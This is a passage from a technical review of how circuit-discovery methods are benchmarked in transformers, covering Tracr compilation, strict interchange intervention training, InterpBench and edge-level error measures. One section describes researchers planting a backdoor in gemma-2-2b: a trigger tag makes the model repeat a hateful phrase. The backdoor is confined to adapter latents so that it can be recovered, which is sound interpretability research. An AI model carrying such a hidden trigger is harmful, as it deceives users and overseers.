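| Output, from the head | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first step has a limited number of possible inputs, so the compiler can store it as a lookup table in an MLP block. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes this technique and how the compiler encodes a selection rule like the one in step 2 as an attention matrix. The averaging head needs the marks from the MLP block, which comes after attention within a layer, so the head has to go in the second layer. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP block are unused.

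This determines the whole circuit. The MLP block reads the token from the embedding, the head reads positions from the embedding and marks from the MLP block, and the output reads the head. Nothing else in the network carries a signal, so researchers know every true node and edge.

The drawback is that a compiled transformer is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). The compiler also keeps the program's variables in mutually perpendicular directions (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). Researchers think that trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Compiled models lack this overlap, which is called superposition.

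A discovery method could therefore do well on compiled models just by finding the parts that aren't zero. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) showed how readable the weights are by training a second network to recover the program from them, which nobody can do for a language model. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved identically to the originals.

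*Tracr* offers a partial remedy by using gradient descent to compress the compiled model into fewer dimensions, so that its variables have to share space. Gupta and colleagues object that this leaves the structure unchanged and that components that were entirely zero stay in the model. Training an ordinary transformer on the same task doesn't solve the problem either, because the transformer may not learn the program. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* cites a comparison in which a transformer trained to reverse a sequence only partly matched the attention pattern in the RASP program.

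### Training a network to match a specified circuit

Interchange intervention training (IIT) lets a researcher choose a network's mechanism and still get ordinary-looking weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down a high-level model, which can be a compiled program, and assigns each of its variables to components of the network. Training then makes the network respond to interventions in the same way as the high-level model.

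The intervention resamples one variable: the model runs on one input, the base, while the variable keeps its value from another, the source. With H for the high-level model, N for the network, b for the base and s for the source, the loss is

L(IIT) = Σ Loss[ H(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) ]

where V is a variable in H, Π(V) is the set of components assigned to it, and the arrow means "takes its value from". The sum is over pairs of inputs.

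In one example, the base is "a x b x" and the source is "x x a a". Using the source's marks (1, 1, 0, 0) changes the program's output from 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2. The network's output must change in the same way when the activations of its assigned MLP block come from the source. A network that had learned to give the right answers but stored the marks elsewhere would fail this test.

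If the loss reaches zero, H is a "causal abstraction" of the network N, meaning that interventions on H correctly predict the effects of the matching interventions on N. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) states this guarantee and adds that results can depend on which components the variables are assigned to.

The guarantee covers only the components that have been assigned a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in a single component. Suppose the network has three components whose outputs add up, with A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and only A belongs to the specified circuit. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4:

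| Component taken from the source | Output | Output the specified circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |

IIT never tests the last three rows, so this network has a perfect loss even though B and C both affect the output. The circuit's label would be wrong. A search like ACDC would keep the edges from B and C because removing either one changes the answer, and the benchmark would count both as spurious.

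Gupta and colleagues added a second loss to deal with this, and called the result strict IIT. It intervenes on a component U that has no assigned variable, and penalises the network if the output moves away from the correct answer y:

L(strict) = Σ Loss[ y(b), N(b; U ← s) ]

In the example, taking B from the source gives 8 instead of 5, so training penalizes the network until B no longer affects the output. A third, ordinary loss keeps the network accurate when there is no intervention.

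Gupta and colleagues trained networks with and without the strictness loss. In the networks trained without it, several components outside the circuit clearly affected the output.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to build InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 small transformers. They compiled the circuits for 85 of the models from RASP programs, generating 26 of the programs with GPT-4 and taking the other 59 from an existing collection, TracrBench. The remaining model implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their main evaluation used 16 of the compiled circuits and added the IOI model. They trained most of the other models later.

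The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, where the compiled ones usually had one or two, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Each head in the program was mapped to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The IOI model has six layers, and its mapping is coarser because each of the three steps in its circuit is mapped to an entire layer.

Training of the 16 main models continued until each passed both kinds of intervention test on all the validation data. Gupta and colleagues then measured how often intervening on each component changed the output. Under resampling, intervening on components outside the circuit almost never changed it. The highest rate was 9%, for one component in the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, even though this model had by far the heaviest strictness penalty. For most components inside the circuits, intervening changed the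 output every time.

#### How realistic are the models?

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of several networks that compute the fraction of "x" tokens. The KL divergence between a model's weight distribution and that of a normally trained model was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the strict IIT model.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a circuit search, ACDC, on each kind of model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for strict IIT models correlated at 0.80 with those for normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. The correlation for plain IIT models was slightly higher, at 0.86, but they considered the gap too small to mean much.

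These checks show that the models are realistic for their size, but they are tiny and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues also found that the models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed the intervention tests perfectly. Methods that rely on gradients could therefore do worse on InterpBench than on a natural model.

Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard because a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large language models. That is reasonable if the simple models are easier in every respect, but their small gradients may make them harder for some methods, so a method that fails on them might still work on large language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note concerns that success on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

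#### Effects outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with other kinds of ablation. Mean ablation of single components gave similar results to resampling, but zero ablation did not. In 8 of the 16 main models, setting at least one component outside the circuit to zero affected the output. The effect was largest for a program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening brackets, where zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. In a program that detects spam words, zeroing a component of the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one outside it changed up to 10% of outputs.

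The strictness loss allows some of this. It stops a component outside the circuit from changing the output when that component's input changes, but the component can still add a constant that later components rely on. Of the three kinds of ablation, only zero ablation removes this constant. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean their circuits "are not entirely true", but they also point to the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. Either way, anyone who uses these models to test a method based on zero ablation should expect some components outside the labelled circuit to look important.

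When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once, the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens got no outputs right to within 0.05. It reached 84% only with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for an output between 0 and 1. The models that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Constants can't explain these losses. Gupta and colleagues attribute them to the severity of the test, since replacing many signals at once can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter. Another possible cause is that training intervened on only one outside component at a time, so small effects that were harmless individually could add up.

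#### How many different circuits does it contain?

InterpBench also has fewer distinct circuits than models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined 84 of the 86 models so that they could train a program on some circuits and test it on others. They excluded one model as defective and another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of 8 other models, which left at most 35 different circuits. Much of the duplication probably arises because many of the later programs apply a function such as square root, cosine or factorial to each number separately. These programs need different lookup tables but can have the same circuit.

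In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the 17 models available at the time. They concluded that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation, and named five models as the most robust. All five are among the eight models in which zero ablation revealed effects outside the circuit. The other models may therefore have cleaner results partly because their circuits have little to compute.

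Adding to the benchmark isn't easy either. Tan and colleagues applied strict IIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench and kept only 8. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

### Why the edges are less certain than the nodes

Both losses in strict IIT intervene on a component's entire output, so each intervention affects every later component that reads it. Training can therefore establish that a component matters, but not which later components use its output.

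In the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the compiled circuit has an edge from the MLP block to the head's value input. A network trained with strict IIT has to store the marks in the assigned MLP block and average them in the assigned head. But the head can also use the marks in its query or key, and the output can read the MLP block directly, as long as every intervention on a whole component gives the right answer. Gupta and colleagues knew that training doesn't constrain a head's separate inputs, and they merged each head's query, key and value inputs into one node when they scored discovery methods.

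Geng and colleagues found another difficulty when they tried to run InterpBench's reference circuits edge by edge. Keeping only the listed edges can omit contributions that the benchmark's own node-level evaluation preserves. To reproduce the node-level results, they had to keep every outgoing edge of every node in the circuit. This increased the circuit from 30 edges to 587 for one task, and from 10 to 72 for the smallest of the ten tasks they used. The enlarged circuits gave the same answers as the node-level evaluation at every scored position.

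The network may not use all 587 edges. Geng and colleagues kept every edge that might carry a needed signal and did not look for the smallest sufficient set, so the true number could be much lower. But the result does mean that a discovered edge can be real even if the benchmark's list omits it, most likely when the edge starts at a node in the circuit. If it starts at a node outside the circuit, the strictness loss gives a better reason to call it spurious.

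Compiled models don't have this problem because their unused edges carry nothing. Strict IIT produces more realistic weights than compilation does, but it leaves the correct circuit somewhat less certain.

### Planting several circuits in one model

A language model uses the same components for many tasks, whereas each InterpBench model has a single circuit. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make such models more like language models by training several circuits into one transformer. They hoped to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are one reason natural networks are hard to interpret.

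The circuits were designed for four small tasks. One task was to check whether a string of brackets is balanced, another was to check whether it has more opening than closing brackets, and the other two were to remove repeated letters from a sequence. After tests confirmed that a transformer could learn each circuit separately, circuits were combined so that they ran through the same MLP blocks but used different attention heads. A token at the start of each input specified the task, and one spare head was assigned to read it.

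Interchange interventions were harder to apply with more than one task. Swapping the task token could leave a bracket task with an input made of letters, for which the high-level model has no answer, so the researchers replaced those letters with random tokens from the right vocabulary. Almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced, so a network trained on them could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Interventions using these strings would also rarely change the answer, and so would teach the network little. The researchers therefore built a dataset with fixed shares of balanced strings and of strings that fail in different ways.

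They also changed strict IIT. The original version intervenes on one outside component at a time, and they suspected that a network could learn to compensate for this. Two spare heads might both duplicate the output of a head in the circuit, with a later MLP block ignoring whichever copy differed. This would resemble the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Their version includes each outside component in the intervention with 50% probability, so it may intervene on one spare head, both or neither. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after the main evaluation.

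Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained and released the combined models but ran out of time to check whether any neurons were polysemantic. They also foresaw a problem with using the models to test sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the cause could be a flaw in the autoencoder or training that had not planted the features as intended.

### Planting a circuit in a pretrained language model

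In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) taught a new behaviour to gemma-2-2b, a language model with over two billion parameters. They left its original weights unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the existing ones. Each adapter converts its input into 64 numbers, called latents, and uses them to adjust the model's activity. In TopKLoRA, only the 8 most active latents in each adapter can have an effect for a given token. The planted-circuit experiment used 63 adapters across nine layers, with 4,032 latents in total.

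The new behaviour was a backdoor. The model repeated a hateful phrase when a prompt began with a trigger tag and answered normally when it began with a different tag. The training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 with the trigger.

Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to control where the model learned the backdoor. Ordinary examples could update every latent, but examples with the trigger could update only the first few latents of each adapter, the planted set. To check that the backdoor had stayed there, they switched off the planted set and tested the model on 4,000 new prompts with the trigger. It never produced the phrase.

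Next they ran their own discovery method on these models. It ranks the latents by their estimated contribution to the backdoor, then tests the top 50 and increasingly larger sets from the top of the ranking. It stops when switching off the selected latents removes the backdoor completely and keeping only those latents preserves it about as well as the whole adapter does.

| Planted latents per adapter | Planted latents in total | Size of recovered circuit (median) | Share inside the planted set: median (range) | Share expected by chance |
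|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
| No routing | – | 200 | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% |

The last row is a control for which Masiak and colleagues trained models on the same data without routing. The recovered circuits overlapped with the first 8 latents of each adapter no more than expected by chance. The search is therefore not biased toward those latents, and the overlap in the other rows reflects where the backdoor is.

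The evidence is strong for the larger planted sets, though each row covers at most three models. The row with one latent per adapter covers only two, because the search found no acceptable circuit in the third. With two latents per adapter, well over half of the recovered circuit typically lay outside the planted set. Some of these extra latents may be unnecessary, since the method tests only certain sizes and can return a circuit larger than the smallest one that works. Others may help the planted latents function when the rest of the adapter is off.

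Gradient routing fixes where the circuit lies but doesn't determine which of the planted latents belong to it. Keeping the whole planted set reproduced the backdoor well enough in only 2 of 11 models, because the set also contains latents that suppress the behaviour. Smaller selections from it worked in all 11. Since only the location is known, researchers can count how many of the recovered latents fall in the right place, which is similar to precision, but they can't calculate recall without a list of the latents that the search should have found.

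The experiment doesn't test edges, because Masiak and colleagues define a circuit as a set of latents. They also traced the computation only in the adapters, although the backdoor depends on the original model to process the prompt and produce the words.

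## How often do discovery methods add wrong edges or miss right ones?

A planted circuit comes with a list of its true edges, so researchers can compare a discovered circuit with it edge by edge. A true edge that the method found is a true positive (TP), and a true edge that it missed is a false negative (FN). A spurious edge is a false positive (FP), and an edge that the method rightly left out is a true negative (TN). The usual measures combine these counts:

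| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the discovered edges that are true |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the true edges that the method found |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of all wrong edges that the method accepted |
| Structural Hamming distance | FP + FN | Number of edges to delete or add to make the circuit right |

These measures all describe a finished circuit. Most methods first score every edge, and the circuit then depends on the cut-off. Edge AUROC avoids choosing a single cut-off. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off is lowered. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

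### Why a high AUROC can go with a poor circuit

Suppose a graph has 32,000 edges, about as many as GPT-2 small's, and 300 of them belong to the circuit. A method finds 90% of the true edges and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. It returns 270 true edges and 1,585 spurious ones, so its precision is about 15%. Its AUROC is still 0.925 if we draw the ROC curve as two straight lines meeting at this one point.

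To raise its precision to 50% with the same recall, the method could accept at most 270 of the 31,700 wrong edges, or 0.85%. It would then accept over 1,300 fewer wrong edges, but its AUROC would rise only from 0.925 to 0.946. AUROC depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of all wrong edges that the method accepts. Because there are so many wrong edges, this rate stays small even when most of the discovered circuit is wrong.

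Structural Hamming distance has a different weakness in that it can favour a method that returns almost no edges when true edges are rare. The method's circuit is 1,615 edges away from the true one, while an empty circuit is only 300 away.

### The InterpBench comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main InterpBench models. The methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, the usual node-level subnetwork probing, and a version of it that puts masks on edges. They computed each method's edge AUROC on each model and compared the results statistically:

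| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on one randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's on another randomly chosen model, and 0.5 means no difference. ACDC clearly beat EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. An earlier evaluation on circuits found by hand and a few compiled ones had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

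The other two comparisons are less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models means only that they did not detect a difference. ACDC's lead over edge-level subnetwork probing is tiny, and the low p-value probably means that the lead was consistent across models. The researchers made ten pairwise comparisons, for which a standard (Bonferroni) correction would require a p-value below 0.005. On a model that checks whether each token has an odd or even length, every method except EAP did better than ACDC.

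Node-level subnetwork probing can't choose edges individually, so it can add wrong edges even when it selects the right nodes. For example, the circuit for the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens has four nodes (the embedding, an MLP block, an attention head and the output) and four edges. If the method selects exactly those nodes, it also includes two wrong edges, which run from the embedding and the MLP block straight to the output. Only four of its six edges are then correct, a precision of 67%.

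Gupta and colleagues suspect that EAP did badly because the models' gradients were very small. When a model gives the right answer with near certainty, a slight change in a signal hardly affects its loss, so EAP can score an edge near zero even if removing it would change the answer. The model may be less certain on the blended prompts that EAP-IG also uses, which would explain why EAP-IG did well.

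Small gradients can explain this only if they shrank unevenly or if they poorly predict the effect of removing the whole signal. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, EAP would rank the edges exactly as before. Gupta and colleagues proposed this explanation after inspecting the gradients and did not test it separately.

Circuits are also harder to recover in InterpBench's models than in directly compiled ones. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version as on the InterpBench version for all but five tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues reported that Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled models, but this is weaker evidence than the same result on InterpBench would be.

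### Counting spurious and missing edges separately

AUROC combines the two kinds of error into one number. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted them separately when they tested a new method called CircuitLasso. The method does not intervene on the network or use gradients. It records the components' activity on many prompts and uses linear regression to predict later activity from earlier activity. It chooses the coefficients A that minimise

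‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where H is the recorded activity. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes weak ones to zero, and the coefficients that remain indicate edges. The method allows no coefficient from a later component to an earlier one.

On the same 16 models, Yin and colleagues found the following averages:

| Method | Spurious edges per model | Missing edges per model | Missing edges as a share of errors | Precision | Recall |
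|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% | 0.705 | 0.398 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% | 0.852 | 0.491 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 72% | 0.514 | 0.299 |

The first two columns show counts, not rates. The 16 circuits have only 53 true edges in total; nine have two each, and the largest have eight. A method that always returned an empty circuit would average 3.3 errors per model. By this measure, EAP was hardly better, with 3.1 errors, while CircuitLasso made 2.3 and EAP-IG made 2.2.

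The errors are also unevenly spread across models, which the averages don't show. EAP-IG added no spurious edges on 12 of the models and five on one, whose program extracts the unique tokens from a string. All of CircuitLasso's spurious edges came from that model and one other. CircuitLasso's average precision is lower partly because an empty circuit is scored as zero precision. When edges are pooled across all the models, about three quarters of those returned by each method were true.

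EAP-IG found one edge and missed the other in all nine two-edge circuits. A two-edge circuit presumably runs from the input to one component and from there to the output, so neither edge is useful without the other. Nine identical results suggest a common cause, perhaps a step in the evaluation that drops one type of edge. If so, the table overstates how many edges EAP-IG misses.

Yin and colleagues also tested the methods on InterpBench's IOI model. Including it raises the average number of errors to 3.16 for CircuitLasso, 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. These averages imply about 16 errors on the IOI model for both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG and 12 for EAP, so EAP made the fewest errors on this model after making the most on the smaller circuits. CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed, as it takes 16 seconds per model compared with 49 for EAP-IG.

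CircuitLasso infers edges from activity alone, so it can add an edge between features that are correlated but don't influence each other. Yin and colleagues applied it to sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, using example sentences from linguistics papers. The method drew an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They call this edge spurious and suggest that the two often occur together in the dataset, as in "He said that himself was hungry".

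### Training a network on known circuits

Tan and colleagues' method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network on models with planted circuits to score each edge, then uses it to score the edges of models it has not seen. The network updates its description of each part of a graph by passing messages from neighbouring parts. Its inputs describe each edge's signal on the clean and corrupted prompts, along with the edge's gradients.

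The messages are there because the importance of one edge can depend on another. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

I(e₁, e₂) = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the effects of ablating each edge alone and δ₁₂ is the effect of ablating both. If two edges are redundant and ablating both raises the loss by 1, the interaction is 1. A network that passes messages can take such dependencies into account when it scores each edge.

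Tan and colleagues used 25 models to train and choose among 46 versions of the method. They then tested the chosen version on 16 other models, none of which had a program or circuit matching one in the first 25. Its median edge AUROC on the test models was 0.946, and half of the results lay between 0.841 and 0.980. A version without message passing scored 0.926.

The second new method adapts PGExplainer, which explains the predictions of graph neural networks. It learns which edges to keep so that the transformer's output stays the same, without using known circuits. Its median score was 0.950. EAP-IG scored higher than both new methods, so the experiment is better evidence that graph learning can work than that it beats existing methods.

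The authors then restricted every method to circuits with no more edges than the true one. The table sets the median precision and recall from this test beside an AUROC that they calculated from every available cut-off:

| Method | Edge AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
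| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Graph network without messages | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Even EAP-IG, with an AUROC of 0.975, typically missed about four in ten true edges when it could return only as many edges as the true circuit has. The graph network also shows how little AUROC can respond to a large change in the circuit. In the main evaluation, removing message passing lowered its AUROC by only 0.02, but its precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and its recall from 0.462 to 0.300. (The AUROC column uses a different version of the graph network, which the selection procedure chose for that calculation.)

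How AUROC is calculated also affects the ranking. In the main evaluation, Tan and colleagues followed Mueller and colleagues and built each curve from ten circuit sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges. In the smallest graph in the test set, which has 110 edges, the first three sizes are too small to include even one edge. When Tan and colleagues used every cut-off instead, PGExplainer's median fell from 0.950 to 0.887 and ACDC moved into first place. The second calculation is also flawed, because ACDC and subnetwork probing contribute at most 16 points each, while the other methods contribute one for every distinct score.

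EAP's result is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which Gupta and colleagues found it the weakest of the five methods. In Tan and colleagues' study, it did much better than both forms of subnetwork probing on models from the same source. The two studies used different sets of models, and Tan and colleagues also used validation data to choose how to turn scores into circuits, including whether to rank edges by raw or absolute scores. Small gradients therefore don't prevent EAP from doing well on models of this kind, and some of its failure in the earlier study may come from how that evaluation used its scores.

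### Why there is no single error rate

ACDC and EAP-IG do well in both studies that include them, but the studies do not give a general error rate for either method. The errors depend heavily on the cut-off for keeping edges. When Tan and colleagues let EAP-IG keep 5% of a model's edges, its median recall was 0.929 and its median precision 0.477. At 10%, it found every true edge in the typical model, but its precision fell to 0.289, or about five spurious edges for every two true ones. Yin and colleagues report an average recall of 0.491 and precision of 0.852 for the same method, but they give no rule for deciding which scores count as edges. Their finding that most errors are missing edges therefore applies only to the circuits they compared, and a lower cut-off could reverse it.

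The studies also count edges differently. Yin and colleagues list between two and eight true edges per circuit. Tan and colleagues report a median of 18 and a maximum of 66 for their test set, counted before merging the inputs to each attention head. For scoring, both Tan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues merge each head's query, key and value inputs, so a method gets full credit for finding an edge to a head's key when the true edge leads to its value.

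Coarse counting can matter even more in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit's accuracy on its task in two ways, keeping either only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second method gave higher accuracy, and the gap grew from 0.22 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.85 in one with 1.4 billion. These figures measure behaviour, not edge recovery, but they show that a coarse test can add many useful edges to an incomplete circuit.

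Errors in the reference circuit add to the uncertainty, since InterpBench's edge labels are less reliable than its node labels. Even in a compiled model, which edges are true depends on the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows this with the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, where one edge carries only token positions to the attention head. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling preserves it because positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so the circuit works without the edge.

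Whether leaving out the position edge counts as an error depends on which list is used as ground truth. In Yin and colleagues' test of the InterpBench model for this program, EAP, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso each found three of the four listed edges and added no spurious ones. If the edge they missed was the position edge, all three methods found the complete circuit under the resampling definition.

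### Which kind of error does more harm?

In explaining the benefits of CircuitLasso's penalty, Yin and colleagues state that spurious edges are generally a bigger problem in practice than missing ones, but they give no experiment to support this. The claim is plausible when someone wants to read the circuit as an explanation. In the example with 32,000 edges, a reader would have to make sense of 1,855 connections, most of which play no part in the behaviour. A spurious edge can also lead an engineer to edit a component that does something else.

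Missing edges matter more when the aim is to remove a behaviour. If a model has a backdoor and the discovered circuit omits one of two routes that can trigger it, disabling the circuit leaves the backdoor working. Missing edges also matter more when the aim is to show that a model does not use some information, such as a person's gender, because a single overlooked route would make that claim false.

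Yin and colleagues' own application is an example, although it concerns features instead of edges. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession and gender were strongly linked. They then found the features related to gender and set them to zero. In the smallest model they tested, the accuracy of predicting gender from the classifier's features fell from 87.4% to 50.1%, about chance. Missing an important gender feature would have left some of the bias in place, while removing an unrelated feature would mainly have risked making the profession predictions less accurate.

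Spurious edges are also easier to correct than missing ones. In the 32,000-edge example, researchers could test each of the 1,855 discovered edges with a separate intervention, but to find the 30 missing edges, they would have to search the 30,145 that the method rejected. A first pass that keeps too many edges is therefore often better when a more careful second pass follows.

Structural Hamming distance counts missing and spurious edges equally, but researchers can weight them differently. If a missing edge counts w times as much as a spurious one, the circuit in the example has a weighted error of 1,585 + 30w, and an empty circuit has 300w. The discovered circuit has the lower error once w exceeds about 5.9. Someone looking for a backdoor might well accept six spurious edges to avoid missing a real one, but someone drawing a diagram for a paper probably would not.

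### What small models can tell us about large ones

The largest graph in Tan and colleagues' test set has 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small and millions in larger models. Circuits also take up a much bigger share of the small graphs. The next table holds recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, and varies only the share of edges that are true.

| Share of edges that are true | Basis for the figure | Precision |
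|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Median circuit in Tan and colleagues' test set | 52% |
| 0.94% | The example with 300 true edges in 32,000 | 15% |
| 0.21% | ACDC's 68-edge Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small | 3.7% |
| 0.04% | Circuits that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B | 0.7% |

The last two rows use the sizes of discovered circuits, since nobody knows the true sizes. The false-positive rate may also be lower in a large model, where many edges could be easy to reject. But a method has to reject wrong edges far more reliably in a large model to reach the same precision, and tests on small graphs can't show that it does.

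The test models in Tan and colleagues' experiments also lack the normalisation layers that rescale signals in ordinary transformers. The planted circuits are easy to distinguish, since resampling a component usually changes every output if it is inside the circuit and almost none if it is outside. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small with the hand-found IOI circuit, leaving out the first MLP block because its status is unclear. Resampling a component changed 2.8% of outputs on average if it was inside the circuit and 0.9% if it was outside. This difference is much smaller, so a method that can identify the components of a planted circuit may not be able to do so in GPT-2 small.

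EAP's results don't fit well with Gupta and colleagues' argument that InterpBench is a minimum test for methods meant for large models. EAP did badly on InterpBench, but it matched hand-found circuits in language models better than ACDC did overall, and it also did well in Tan and colleagues' later test on planted circuits. A poor result on InterpBench is therefore a good reason to look for a fault in the method or its settings, but not enough to rule the method out for larger models.

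## Can circuits found by hand serve as ground truth?

Planted circuits exist only in small or specially trained networks. To test a method on an ordinary language model, researchers need another reference, and since 2023 they have usually used a circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues began this practice when they introduced ACDC. They treated every edge in the hand-found circuit as true and every other edge in the model as false, then computed the edge AUROC.

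Three circuits found by hand in language models have served as ground truth: IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model with no MLP blocks has to name the next argument of a Python function while writing the function's documentation. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak worked out this circuit in 2023, and Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out the Greater-Than circuit the same year.

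### How people found the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with path patching. For each head, they replaced only the signal that runs directly to the output with the corresponding signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads, the name movers, stood out for raising the logit difference. Next they patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They then patched the paths into those four and found the heads that detect the repetition.

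Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. The name movers gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. When the researchers passed names through the name movers' weights directly, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" claims that 26 heads, sorted into seven classes, carry out most of the task. Besides faithfulness, the paper tests whether every head matters. With certain other heads already removed, removing any given head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The paper also tests completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, which should then still behave alike. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets that left their logit differences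 as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest test. They also left the MLP blocks out of their analysis. Disabling any single block except the first did little harm, but disabling all the later blocks together left the model unable to do the task.

### From a diagram to a list of edges

A published circuit must be converted into a list of edges before it can serve as ground truth for edges. The IOI diagram shows connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. For Greater-Than, they dropped many of the edges leading into one group of heads because those edges would have made up more than half of the circuit. For Docstring, they rebuilt the edges from the descriptions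 by Heimersheim and Janiak, who had tested their heads but lacked software for testing individual edges.

The first four rows of the table come from this work. The last two come from Geng and colleagues, who made their own versions of the same circuits and probably counted edges somewhat differently.

| | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, 2023 version | 1,041 | 262 | 37 |
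| Task score, full model | 4.11 | 84% | 0.48 |
| Task score, reference circuit | 3.24 | 72% | −1.6 |
| ACDC's edge AUROC | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Edges, 2026 version | 963 | 235 | 24 |
| Held-out answers, reference circuit | 99.0% | 99.7% | 34.0% |

The task score is a logit difference for IOI and Docstring and a probability difference for Greater-Than. The last row is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, it is the share on which the circuit gave a correct later year.

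The IOI and Greater-Than references do well, but the Docstring reference does not. Its logit difference of −1.6 means that, on average, it gives a wrong argument a higher logit than the right one. Yet this is the reference that ACDC matched best. An ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely resembled it and had a similarly poor logit difference of −1.7. The high AUROC here shows that ACDC and two people found similar edges, but those edges can't do the task on their own.

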